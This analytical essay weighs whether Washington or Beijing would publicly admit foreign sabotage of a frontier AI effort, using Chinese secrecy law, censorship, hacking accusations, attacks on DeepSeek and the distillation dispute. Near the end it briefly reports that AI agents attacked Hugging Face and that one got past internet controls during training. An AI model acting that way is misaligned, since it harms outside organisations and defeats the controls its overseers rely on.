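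But the law does little to stop the government from disclosing secrets. If an agency decides that its work requires publishing a secret, official publication automatically declassifies it. Regulations that China's State Council (2024) issued under the law also forbid officials to classify anything they are legally required to disclose. This ban would make little difference after an attack on an AI company, because the incident-reporting rules require reports to officials but not to the public.

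### From the regulator to the censor

The Cyberspace Administration of China receives the incident reports and is also the country's main regulator of online content. It hears first about a damaged data centre and can tell platforms what to remove before the story spreads. Newspapers and broadcasters take instructions from the Communist Party's propaganda departments.

The Chinese authorities do not usually publish their instructions to the media, but some leak. In August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing. Instructions obtained by China Digital Times, a website based in California, told Chinese sites to use only reports from the state news agency Xinhua and other authoritative sources. Residents had already filmed the fireball, so the authorities could not deny the explosions, but they could control how the media explained them. About six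 months later, the government published its finding that the cause was an accident involving badly stored chemicals. If a data centre in Inner Mongolia exploded, Beijing would probably acknowledge the fire quickly but could take months to say what had caused it.

If platforms find a post that may reveal a state secret, the secrecy law also requires them to stop its circulation, keep the records and report it without waiting for an instruction. They must then delete it when the authorities ask. China Services Info's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* explains that the secrecy requirements cover every step from producing information online to spreading it. A platform that is unsure about a post has good reason to remove it, because it could be punished for leaving up a leak but loses little by deleting a harmless rumour.

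The MSS has published its own accusations on WeChat since it opened an account there in 2023, so the ministry that investigates an attack can also announce it. State media then repeat the announcement. In the forecast, a post on that account would count as an admission, as would a statement by a foreign ministry spokesman or by CNCERT, the state's computer emergency response team. A report by the state broadcaster CCTV is harder to classify. If the report only quotes an engineer from a private security firm, no government agency has endorsed the claim, so it is better not to count it.

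### What censorship cannot reach

Chinese censors have no authority over foreign newspapers, which sometimes obtain Chinese secrets. The New York Times story about chips concerned an operation by the security ministry itself. Martin mentions leaked technical documents, reported by Recorded Future News earlier in 2026, that appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. An account of a failed training run could leak too, although these cases do not show how often such leaks occur.

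Chinese AI companies also have staff, customers and investors abroad. ByteDance has large offices in Singapore and the United States, where employees could talk to reporters at less risk than their colleagues in Beijing. Customers anywhere would notice an interruption to a chatbot. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and two younger developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose information that would move their share price, although the regulator can waive this where another jurisdiction's law forbids it. DeepSeek is not listed, so it has no such duty.

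Finally, the attacker may reveal the attack. In late June 2022, an anonymous user of a hacking forum claimed to be selling Shanghai police records on a billion Chinese citizens. Foreign reporters called people named in a free sample of the data, and several confirmed their details. The social media platform Weibo blocked searches about the leak, and the authorities did not publicly confirm it. The seller had to advertise the records to find a buyer, but a foreign intelligence service that sabotaged a Chinese laboratory would gain nothing by revealing it unless it wanted to intimidate Beijing.

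### Accusations of American hacking

Chinese agencies have publicly blamed the United States for attacks on a university, two technology companies and the centre that keeps the country's standard time. The table measures each delay from the earliest date given, because the agencies did not say when they discovered the attacks.

| Target | Earliest date given | Public accusation | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
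| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Police notice, June 2022 | 5 September 2022 | About 10 weeks after the notice |
| Advanced materials institution | 19 August 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 4 months |
| Smart energy and digital technology company | May 2023 | 18 December 2024 | 19 months |
| National Time Service Center | 25 March 2022 | 19 October 2025 | Almost 43 months |

In June 2022 police in Xi'an announced that they were investigating a cyberattack on the city's Northwestern Polytechnical University, which specialises in aeronautical and space research. They said the attack appeared to be the work of foreign hackers, but did not name a country. China's national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 then accused the US National Security Agency (NSA). They alleged that the NSA had controlled tens of thousands of network devices in China and stolen more than 140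 gigabytes of valuable data, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The accusers admitted a serious security failure, but did not claim that the NSA had destroyed anything.

They published more evidence than Beijing usually does. In reports that September they listed 41 hacking tools, many of which matched or resembled NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked years earlier. They also said 98% of the attacks took place during American office hours. Both points suggest an American attacker, but anyone could have copied the leaked tools, and a hacker in another country can choose to work American hours.

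The December 2024 accusation came from CNCERT. According to Global Times, a state newspaper, intruders at the materials institution exploited a flaw in a document-security system and took over the server that distributed software updates. They used it to send malicious programs to more than 270 computers, then stole trade secrets. A saboteur could corrupt an AI developer's software the same way, but CNCERT alleged only theft.

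CNCERT's first notice contained little technical evidence. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks* reported that the notice blamed an unnamed American intelligence agency. A month later, CNCERT published longer reports on both attacks. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) gives the date of the first intrusion, taken from one of those reports. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then demanded that Washington stop, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM urges US to stop wrongdoing after cyberattacks revealed*. The ministry also replies to accusations against Chinese firms. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports one such reply, from September 2026.

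CNCERT did not name either victim. Beijing could likewise disclose an attack on its AI effort without embarrassing a particular company. A CNCERT statement that foreign hackers had halted model training at "an artificial intelligence enterprise" would count as an admission, but not if it described the victim only as "a technology company".

The time centre case comes closest to sabotage. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) reports the MSS's account. In March 2022, the ministry said, the NSA began stealing information from staff members' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. From April 2023 it used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and explore the network. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it used 42 tools against several internal systems and tried to reach the high-precision ground-based timing system. The ministry warned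 that interference with Beijing Time could disrupt communications, finance, electricity and transport.

China's Ministry of State Security therefore described successful espionage and a failed attempt to gain more dangerous access. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports the ministry's claim that the NSA wanted a position from which to "disable and sabotage" the timing system. The ministry also said that it had responded effectively at every stage and cut off the attack, and it reported no interruption to the time service.

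The ministry announced the attack about 16 months after the latest activity for which it gave a date. It missed the forecast's 12-month deadline if it had understood the attack by June 2024, but met the deadline if it was still tracing the intruders in late 2024.

The MSS claimed to have evidence but gave none in its WeChat post, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). CNCERT separately published a technical analysis. The Record reports that neither China's allies nor private companies elsewhere supported the accusation, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. An unproven accusation would still count as an admission, but someone studying how openly Beijing treats real attacks cannot be sure that all of them happened as described.

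Beijing has made such accusations more often since 2023. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that several Chinese organisations and government bodies began accusing Washington after years of being accused themselves. In April 2025, Harbin police named three alleged NSA agents over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. The recent cases are therefore a better guide to what Beijing would do now than its behaviour before 2022.

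### The attacks on DeepSeek

The closest known Chinese case to an attack on frontier AI came in January 2025, when attackers disrupted DeepSeek's online services. The company released its R1 model on 20 January and became famous worldwide within days. At 00:06 Beijing time on 28 January, it announced that large-scale malicious attacks had hit its services, according to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*. It temporarily restricted new registrations to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers.

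DeepSeek did not name an attacker or describe the attacks. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that the disruption lasted several days and that DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment. Most of the public detail came from Chinese security companies, which could observe some of the traffic from outside.

XLab, which belongs to the security company QAX, dated the first attacks to 3 January. It told Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) that they came in three phases:

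1. On five days between 3 and 13 January it saw suspicious requests arriving through proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide where traffic comes from.
2. On 20 January, and again from 22 to 26 January, attackers mainly used reflection. They sent small requests to many servers while pretending to be DeepSeek, and the servers' larger replies flooded the company.
3. On 27 and 28 January they returned to proxies, sending many requests that imitated ordinary users and were harder to filter out.

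These are all distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic. Someone also tried to guess users' passwords on 28 January. Two days later, XLab told Global Times that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks (*Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*, 2025). This second account began with the reflection attacks and did not mention the earlier proxy attacks, so XLab's chronology is less certain than its exact dates suggest.

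Other companies supported the basic account. NSFOCUS recorded waves of attacks on 25, 26 and 27 January and described the same reflection methods. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) examined samples of the software behind both botnets, though it relied on XLab for the claim that they had attacked DeepSeek. All three companies are Chinese, but anyone could see that DeepSeek had restricted registrations. There is little reason to doubt that attacks took place.

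The evidence about who was responsible is much weaker. CCTV's social media account Yuyuan Tantian quoted an expert who said all the attacking internet addresses were American, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025). XLab had found this only for the password attacks, and half of those addresses were exits from virtual private networks, which hide a user's real location. It traced other attacks to addresses in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. The BBC could not verify the claim of an American origin, according to *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025), a report carried by Saudi Gazette.

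The botnets do not help to identify the attacker. HailBot and RapperBot were services for hire, so anyone who paid could have ordered an attack on DeepSeek. XLab said that each botnet attacked more than 100 targets a day in many countries. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running RapperBot, but they did not claim that he worked for the government, so the botnet's American link is poor evidence that the American government was behind the attack.

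XLab's experts told Global Times that attacks on technology companies have many motives, from commercial competition to state-backed attempts to hold back Chinese industry. This is close to an accusation of sabotage, but the experts were speaking generally and worked for a private company. The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025) reports that CCTV, citing QAX, instead described the password attacks as an effort to find out how DeepSeek works, which would make them attempted espionage.

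The attacks disrupted DeepSeek's service to customers, and nobody reported that they had harmed its models or training. DeepSeek's announcement was a company disclosure, and the state media reports relied on private experts, so neither was an admission by the state. Even a ministry statement about these attacks would have been a borderline case, because a blocked registration page is not a setback to AI development. But state media did not treat disruption at a leading AI company as shameful. They reported it and linked it to the United States within two or three days, though they had little to hide by then because DeepSeek had already told its customers.

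### Losses that Beijing left unexplained

Beijing said much less about a submarine that reportedly sank at a shipyard in Wuhan in May or June 2024. Satellite photographs from June showed floating cranes at the pier, and Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, drew attention to the unusual activity that summer. In September the Wall Street Journal, citing American officials, reported that the vessel was the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, and China is not known to have confirmed the sinking since.

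The photographs supported the claim that something had gone wrong, but the claim about nuclear power came mainly from American officials. Nobody produced evidence of sabotage. The case shows that Beijing may refuse to acknowledge a serious loss in a prestigious programme even after foreigners have exposed it. It may do the same with an AI project, although a navy has stronger traditions of secrecy than a commercial AI company.

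The crash of China Eastern Flight 5735 was impossible to hide. On 21 March 2022 the Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Chinese officials denied that the crash was intentional and said they had found no technical fault or weather problem preceding it, according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. As of May 2026 the aviation regulator had published no final report, although international rules ask for one within a year where possible.

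American investigators had helped examine the flight recorders because the aircraft was American-made. On 1 May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board released their findings under the Freedom of Information Act. The data showed someone had moved the fuel switches for both engines to cutoff at cruising altitude. Aviation experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the dive was deliberate and appeared to follow a struggle for control in the cockpit. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) notes that Chinese authorities have reportedly cited national security as the reason for withholding their report.

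The evidence points to somebody inside the cockpit, not a foreign state. But the case resembles a cover story for sabotage, because the public could see the damage while the authorities withheld evidence that it was deliberate. That evidence became public more than four years after the crash, through a foreign agency that had its own copy of the data. After an attack on a Chinese AI cluster, a foreign chip supplier might hold some evidence, but probably much less than the American crash investigators had. If the cluster used Huawei's chips, there might be no foreign supplier to ask.

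Foreign exposure did not lead to a Chinese admission about the submarine, and Beijing also stayed silent about the Shanghai police records. This suggests that *L*, the extra harm from getting caught in the earlier section's decision rule, may be low for Beijing when censors can keep a foreign report from most of the Chinese public. In that section's first invented case, the harm from admission is *A* = 6 and *L* = 4, so Beijing should admit the attack only when the chance of exposure exceeds 0.6. If censorship cuts *L* to 1, that threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86.

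Censorship may also reduce the harm from exposure itself. If a report that circulates only abroad brings half of *A*, Beijing loses 3 + 1 = 4 units from exposure, less than the 6 units it would lose by admitting the attack. It would then do better to hide the sabotage even if it were certain foreign newspapers would reveal it. This result assumes that admission hurts Beijing, so it no longer holds if Beijing expects to gain from accusing Washington.

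### Foiled attacks and successful ones

One reading of these cases is that Beijing publicises espionage and foiled attacks but hides damage, because exposing a spy makes a state look vigilant while losing a submarine or an AI model makes it look weak. If this is right, the MSS would announce an attempt to break into a Chinese AI cluster but conceal the loss of a training run.

Alternatively, Beijing may publicise what it can blame on a foreign government and hide what it can't. Beijing blamed a foreign culprit in the cases of the university, the two technology companies and the time centre, but nobody has identified one in the cases of the submarine and the airliner. Most of these cases fit both explanations equally well. But if a foreign state's sabotage succeeded, Beijing would hide it under the first explanation and announce it under the second.

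| Case | Harm done | Sign of a foreign state's involvement? | Official explanation to the public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University and technology companies | Stolen data | Alleged by Beijing | Yes |
| Time centre | Stolen data; attempted sabotage | Alleged by Beijing | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Interrupted service | Unproven hints in state media | No official attribution known |
| Shanghai police records | Stolen data | None | No |
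| Wuhan submarine | Vessel reportedly sunk | None | No |
| China Eastern | 132 deaths | None | No final report by May 2026 |

None of the cases is a confirmed act of foreign sabotage that did serious damage inside China. The DeepSeek case comes closest and slightly favours the second explanation, since state media publicised a successful disruption and blamed it on American IP addresses. But the attacker may not have been a state, the damage was temporary, and the company had already announced the disruption.

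An older case also favours the second explanation. In April 1955 a bomb destroyed the Kashmir Princess, an Air India aircraft that Beijing had chartered to take delegates to a conference in Indonesia, and killed 16 people. Beijing immediately blamed the secret services of the United States and of Chiang Kai-shek, whose government ruled Taiwan. Police in Hong Kong, then a British colony, concluded that an airport cleaner, who had fled to Taiwan, had planted the bomb. Beijing was willing to publicise successful sabotage, but it could hardly have kept this attack secret, because the plane had crashed abroad and left survivors. The case is more than 70 years old, and the attack did not reveal a weakness in a strategic Chinese project.

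Counting the cases would not settle the matter, because any sabotage that Beijing hid would be missing from the table. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether an attack that Beijing calls foiled really failed. The MSS said that it stopped the NSA before any harm came to the timing system, and the absence of visible disruption supports that claim. But an attack on an AI cluster could ruin six weeks of training without causing any disruption that the public would see. The ministry could announce the break-in, accuse Washington and praise its officers for stopping the intruders, but leave out the lost training run. Beijing would then have a public grievance without admitting the damage, and under the forecast's rule the answer would be no.

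## Weighing prestige against the uses of grievance

Whether a government would admit the damage as well as the attack depends partly on politics. Leaders in Washington and Beijing have tied their reputations to AI, so a successful attack would embarrass them. But each side can also gain by presenting the other as the aggressor.

### What each leadership has staked

The Trump administration presents American leadership in AI as the president's achievement. A June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), has a heading about "driving American AI dominance" and credits him with securing the country's lead. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The department still described the United States as the global leader in advanced computing, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access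 to advanced SI chips*.

Investors have staked a great deal too, including in Anthropic's record listing, and they can change their minds quickly. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value after DeepSeek's R1 made people doubt that AI needed so many expensive chips. Although that fall followed a rival's success rather than an attack, it suggests that news of a wrecked American training run could cost shareholders far more than the lost computing time.

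Xi Jinping personally oversees Chinese technology policy. In 2023 he created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a secretive Communist Party body that outranks the ministries. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a long-time aide to Xi who sits on the party's seven-member top committee. In a November 2026 New York Times report, Buckley and Barnes quote Ding calling computing power "a major indicator of overall national power" and Xi telling senior officials in January to adopt "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies.

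China's official line is that its AI comes from self-reliance, but Xi also complains about "chokeholds", meaning foreign restrictions on technologies that China cannot yet make itself. Chinese leaders therefore do admit that foreigners are holding the country back. They can say so without embarrassment because Washington decides on American export bans, and nobody in Beijing failed to prevent them. Admitting sabotage would be embarrassing, because somebody in China was supposed to stop the saboteur.

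### Who would get the blame

American politicians already blame each other for failing to protect the country's lead. In November Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If an official announced that a foreign service had ruined a frontier model, Congress would ask why the developer's security had failed and what the intelligence agencies had known. The White House could blame the company, unless it had just praised that company as proof of American dominance.

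In China, much of the blame would fall on the Ministry of State Security, which runs counterintelligence. Its minister, Chen Yixin, has repeatedly described the "anti-blockade struggle" as one of its main duties this year, according to Buckley and Barnes. After a successful attack, Chen would have to decide whether to publicise his own ministry's failure, and he would have good reason to recommend silence. Xi could overrule him, perhaps to make an example of somebody.

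Concern for prestige can also lead a government to admit sabotage. If a flagship model is a year late and everybody can see it, people may conclude that its makers are incompetent. The government might then prefer to say that foreigners had wrecked the project. This excuse works best when the delay is already public and the attack was hard to prevent, so a missile strike would be a better excuse than a stolen password.

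An attacked state can also use the attack to ask allies for sanctions, lawmakers for money, and its public for patience with a faster or less cautious programme. Both governments have used grievances over AI in the 2026 dispute over distillation, although the American complaint is about copying rather than damage.

### The distillation dispute

American companies made the first accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, as Defense One (2026) reports. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

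The White House followed on 23 April with a memo to federal agencies. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American systems on an industrial scale, but he named no companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) points out that Trump was about to visit Beijing. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about three of the companies, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

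On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the accusation more specific. It named six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It listed the American models that each had allegedly copied, dated the activity to late 2024 or earlier, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the state had directed it. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) suggested that the charge could complicate Trump's meeting with Xi, which was due later that month.

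Beijing answered each time within a day. In April the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the memo "a slanderous smear against China's achievements" in AI, according to Anews. In September his colleague Mao Ning credited those achievements to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using distillation as a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The same article reports that Beijing had accused American developers in July of training on Chinese models' output. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the charge to contain Chinese developers.

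The United States was slower to impose penalties than to make accusations. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of offenders and let the president decide whether to sanction them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table". By mid-October the administration had blacklisted nobody for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A second bill, described in *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026), would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing distillation.

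The toughest measure came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The timing alone doesn't show that the rule was punishment for distillation.

### Theft flatters the victim

An accusation of theft implies that the victim has something worth stealing. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP. Kratsios had written in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reports. The three agencies added that the famous $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek's model was misleading because it left out the value of the copied data. American officials could thus use the charge to present a Chinese success that had embarrassed American companies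 as evidence of American superiority.

The accusation was somewhat embarrassing because it meant that American companies had failed to stop the copying for well over a year. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the campaigns threatened to close the gap with American firms, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress. So the administration was willing to admit that the American lead was vulnerable, at least when it could say at the same time that the lead still existed.

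To admit sabotage, officials would have to say that a rival had set an American laboratory back by weeks or months, and they could hardly add, as they could in the distillation case, that the rival was bound to stay behind. The distillation case is therefore weak evidence that Washington would admit damage.

It is better evidence about diplomacy. The memo came shortly before one Trump-Xi summit and the advisory shortly before another. The November chip rule came days before the two leaders' third summit of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The administration went ahead all three times, although an approaching summit is often given as a reason to keep quiet about an attack. But nobody outside the government knows how many other accusations it postponed, and accusing companies of copying is a much smaller provocation than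 accusing a state of sabotage.

The White House responded about 10 weeks after the companies' February accusations, and the agencies named the Chinese firms about seven months after the accusations. Both steps would fall within the forecast's 12-month window. But the companies had already made the matter public and wanted the government's help. A developer worried about its share price might not want officials to discuss a ruined training run.

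### A Chinese setback that nobody announced

A setback at two Chinese companies in November 2026 is a better test of how Beijing talks about damage. Z.AI missed its plan to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did not immediately comment. Three days earlier, it had released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed it performed as well as models about three or four times its size.

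The Chinese government complained loudly about the chip rule without suggesting that it would work. Guo called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026), and said it suppressed China's high-tech industries. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times then predicted that it would not curb the country's steady progress in AI. Beijing can make both claims as long as the harm stays vague, but it would find it harder to claim steady progress while admitting the loss of a specific model.

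The comparison with sabotage is imperfect, because the officials spoke more than a week before the delays became public and may not have known about them. Z.AI also had its own reason to keep quiet, since blaming American safeguards would have confirmed that it had been relying on American models. Moonshot has denied that its recent gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A laboratory that had lost a training run to foreign hackers could say so without making such an admission. Even so, the case suggests that a Chinese government with a popular grievance and a real setback will publicise only the grievance.

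### How the public might react

Leaders may fear that an admission would produce demands for revenge. Survey experiments suggest that such demands depend on how the attacker did the damage and whether anyone died. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, summarises earlier research in which people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, though the reason is still unsettled.

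Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of invented attacks on infrastructure (*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 2021). Of the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained more of this effect than fear did. Since corrupted weights or a failed cooling pump would normally kill nobody, an American president could probably admit that kind of sabotage without losing control of the response. An explosion that killed engineers would be much more dangerous to admit and much harder to conceal.

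The political risk of admitting sabotage also depends on what the president says next. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz gave 1,127 American adults a story about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. When the president in the story stayed out, 33% of respondents disapproved. When he threatened to intervene and then stayed out, 49% did. The survey is old and concerned an invasion, so its figures may not hold for a cyberattack. It does suggest that the risk lies in promising retaliation and then doing nothing. A president who admits the sabotage and promises only an investigation avoids that risk.

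The best comparable work on China concerns territorial disputes. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Chinese citizens. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when nothing followed it. Approval also rose when the researchers reminded respondents of past injustices by foreign powers, or justified restraint by pointing to future success.

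These results should make an accusation attractive to Beijing. It can denounce a foreign attack, recall earlier humiliations and promise that China will prevail, all without retaliating. But nobody asked these respondents how they would judge a government that had failed to protect one of the country's most prestigious projects. People in China may also hide criticism of the government when answering surveys. The experiments suggest that appeals to grievance are popular there, but they don't show whether those appeals stay popular once the government admits a serious loss.

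### Would an attack free the victim to go faster?

A government could use an attack to justify faster AI development. The attack shows that a rival considers the technology worth a serious risk. Any rule that slows the victim's own developers then looks like help for the attacker, and lawmakers come under pressure to drop the rule or pay for a crash programme. Leaders who expect this reaction have a reason to announce the attack.

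Iran provides the clearest precedent for a government admitting sabotage of a prestigious strategic programme and using it to justify taking the programme further. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the centrifuges at Natanz, its main uranium enrichment plant. Officials first reported only an incident in the electrical network. Later that day the head of the nuclear programme called the explosion nuclear terrorism, and Iran soon blamed Israel. On 13 April Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20%, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack.

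But Iran had a specific limit to break. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped its enrichment at 3.67%, and every step beyond the cap gave it leverage in the talks with world powers in Vienna. No treaty caps the size of American or Chinese AI models, so neither government could respond to sabotage as clearly. Washington could loosen safety rules, speed up permits for data centres or walk away from AI talks with Beijing. Beijing could also walk away from the talks, and could direct more money and chips to its leading laboratories.

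The distillation dispute gives this argument little support. Most of the American proposals that followed would penalise Chinese companies or improve security at American ones, and none of the main ones would relax a safety rule for American developers to make up for the theft. A directive that Trump signed in June comes closest. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, it orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI more quickly and to protect American models from Chinese distillation. But the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive itself, also requires the systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed.

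*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, draws the opposite lesson from the same grievance. It argues that Congress should punish model theft because a longer American lead would give developers more time to make their systems safe. That argument would be harder to make after a successful act of sabotage, because sabotage shortens the lead. A frightened government that had just lost six months would have less time for caution, so sabotage is a better argument for haste than theft is.

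Permission to move faster also does little for a developer that lacks computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough of it for training. If saboteurs destroyed a Chinese cluster, public anger would not supply new Nvidia processors. American developers can buy new chips more easily, and politicians can remove some of their other obstacles, such as permits and safety rules. The prospect of going faster should therefore tempt American leaders more than Chinese ones.

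### Security controls and pauses

An admission could just as well produce demands to slow down. In *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,022 Israelis, using invented television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Those who saw the reports became more supportive of strict cybersecurity regulation because they felt more threatened. Those who saw reports of attacks without casualties tended to favour government oversight. Israelis live with more frequent attacks than Americans or Chinese do, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the result contradicts the idea that a frightened public mainly wants fewer restrictions on its developers.

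American companies paused some of their work in 2026 after accidents that involved no foreign state. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got past internet controls during a training run. Between the two announcements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace frontier development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

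The political response was milder. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. If the government reacted this mildly to systems that had broken into other organisations, it is unlikely to order a long halt after a foreign state attacked an American developer. It would find it easier to call for tighter security, which could also slow research because background checks, isolated networks and restricted access take up engineers' time.

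Fear of a pause is a weak reason for Washington to conceal an attack, because the developer would probably have to stop anyway while it looked for the intruder and checked its saved copies of the model. Concealment would only keep Congress from using the attack to argue for permanent rules, which a Democratic Congress might well do from January 2027.

The accidents of 2026 also make an accusation harder to believe. OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If Washington blamed a foreign service for corrupting a training run, reporters would ask how it knew that the developer's own agents hadn't done it. Officials might have to release intelligence or accept that some of the public would suspect them of covering up a domestic failure.

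### The balance in Washington

Grievance probably outweighs prestige in Washington, though not by much. The administration has accused China publicly at awkward diplomatic moments, and many members of Congress want tougher measures against Chinese AI. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has backed the sanctions bill and the chip rule. His committee also urged lawmakers to have model copying treated as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Such politicians would have a much stronger case after sabotage, and the surveys suggest they could make it without setting off uncontrollable demands for war.

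The size of the loss could reverse this. Officials could present a three-week setback followed by a recovery as proof of both Chinese aggression and American resilience. But if a developer lost its best model and its lead, announcing it would hurt the markets, reassure the attacker and contradict the claim of American dominance. Washington would therefore probably be most willing to discuss moderate damage, and damage that a company or newspaper has already made public. It would also gain less politically from accusing Russia or North Korea than from accusing China, while suffering the same embarrassment.

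### The balance in Beijing

Beijing can get most of the benefit of a grievance by accusing the United States of a break-in, and it can protect its prestige by leaving out the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accusation is worth 5 units to Beijing. Admitting that the intruders also destroyed a model adds 1 unit of sympathy but loses 3 units of prestige, which leaves 3. If Beijing omits the damage and nobody finds out, it keeps all 5. If somebody does find out, it gains the sympathy, loses the prestige and loses 1 more unit for the omission, which leaves 2. If the chance of discovery is *q*, omitting the damage has an expected value of 5 − 3*q*, so it is the better choice when *q* is below two-thirds.

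Washington has the same option, but *q* is probably higher there than in Beijing, where censors can hide the damage from the domestic audience that matters most to the party. The National Time Service Center accusation is consistent with that choice, since the ministry reported no damage to the time service.

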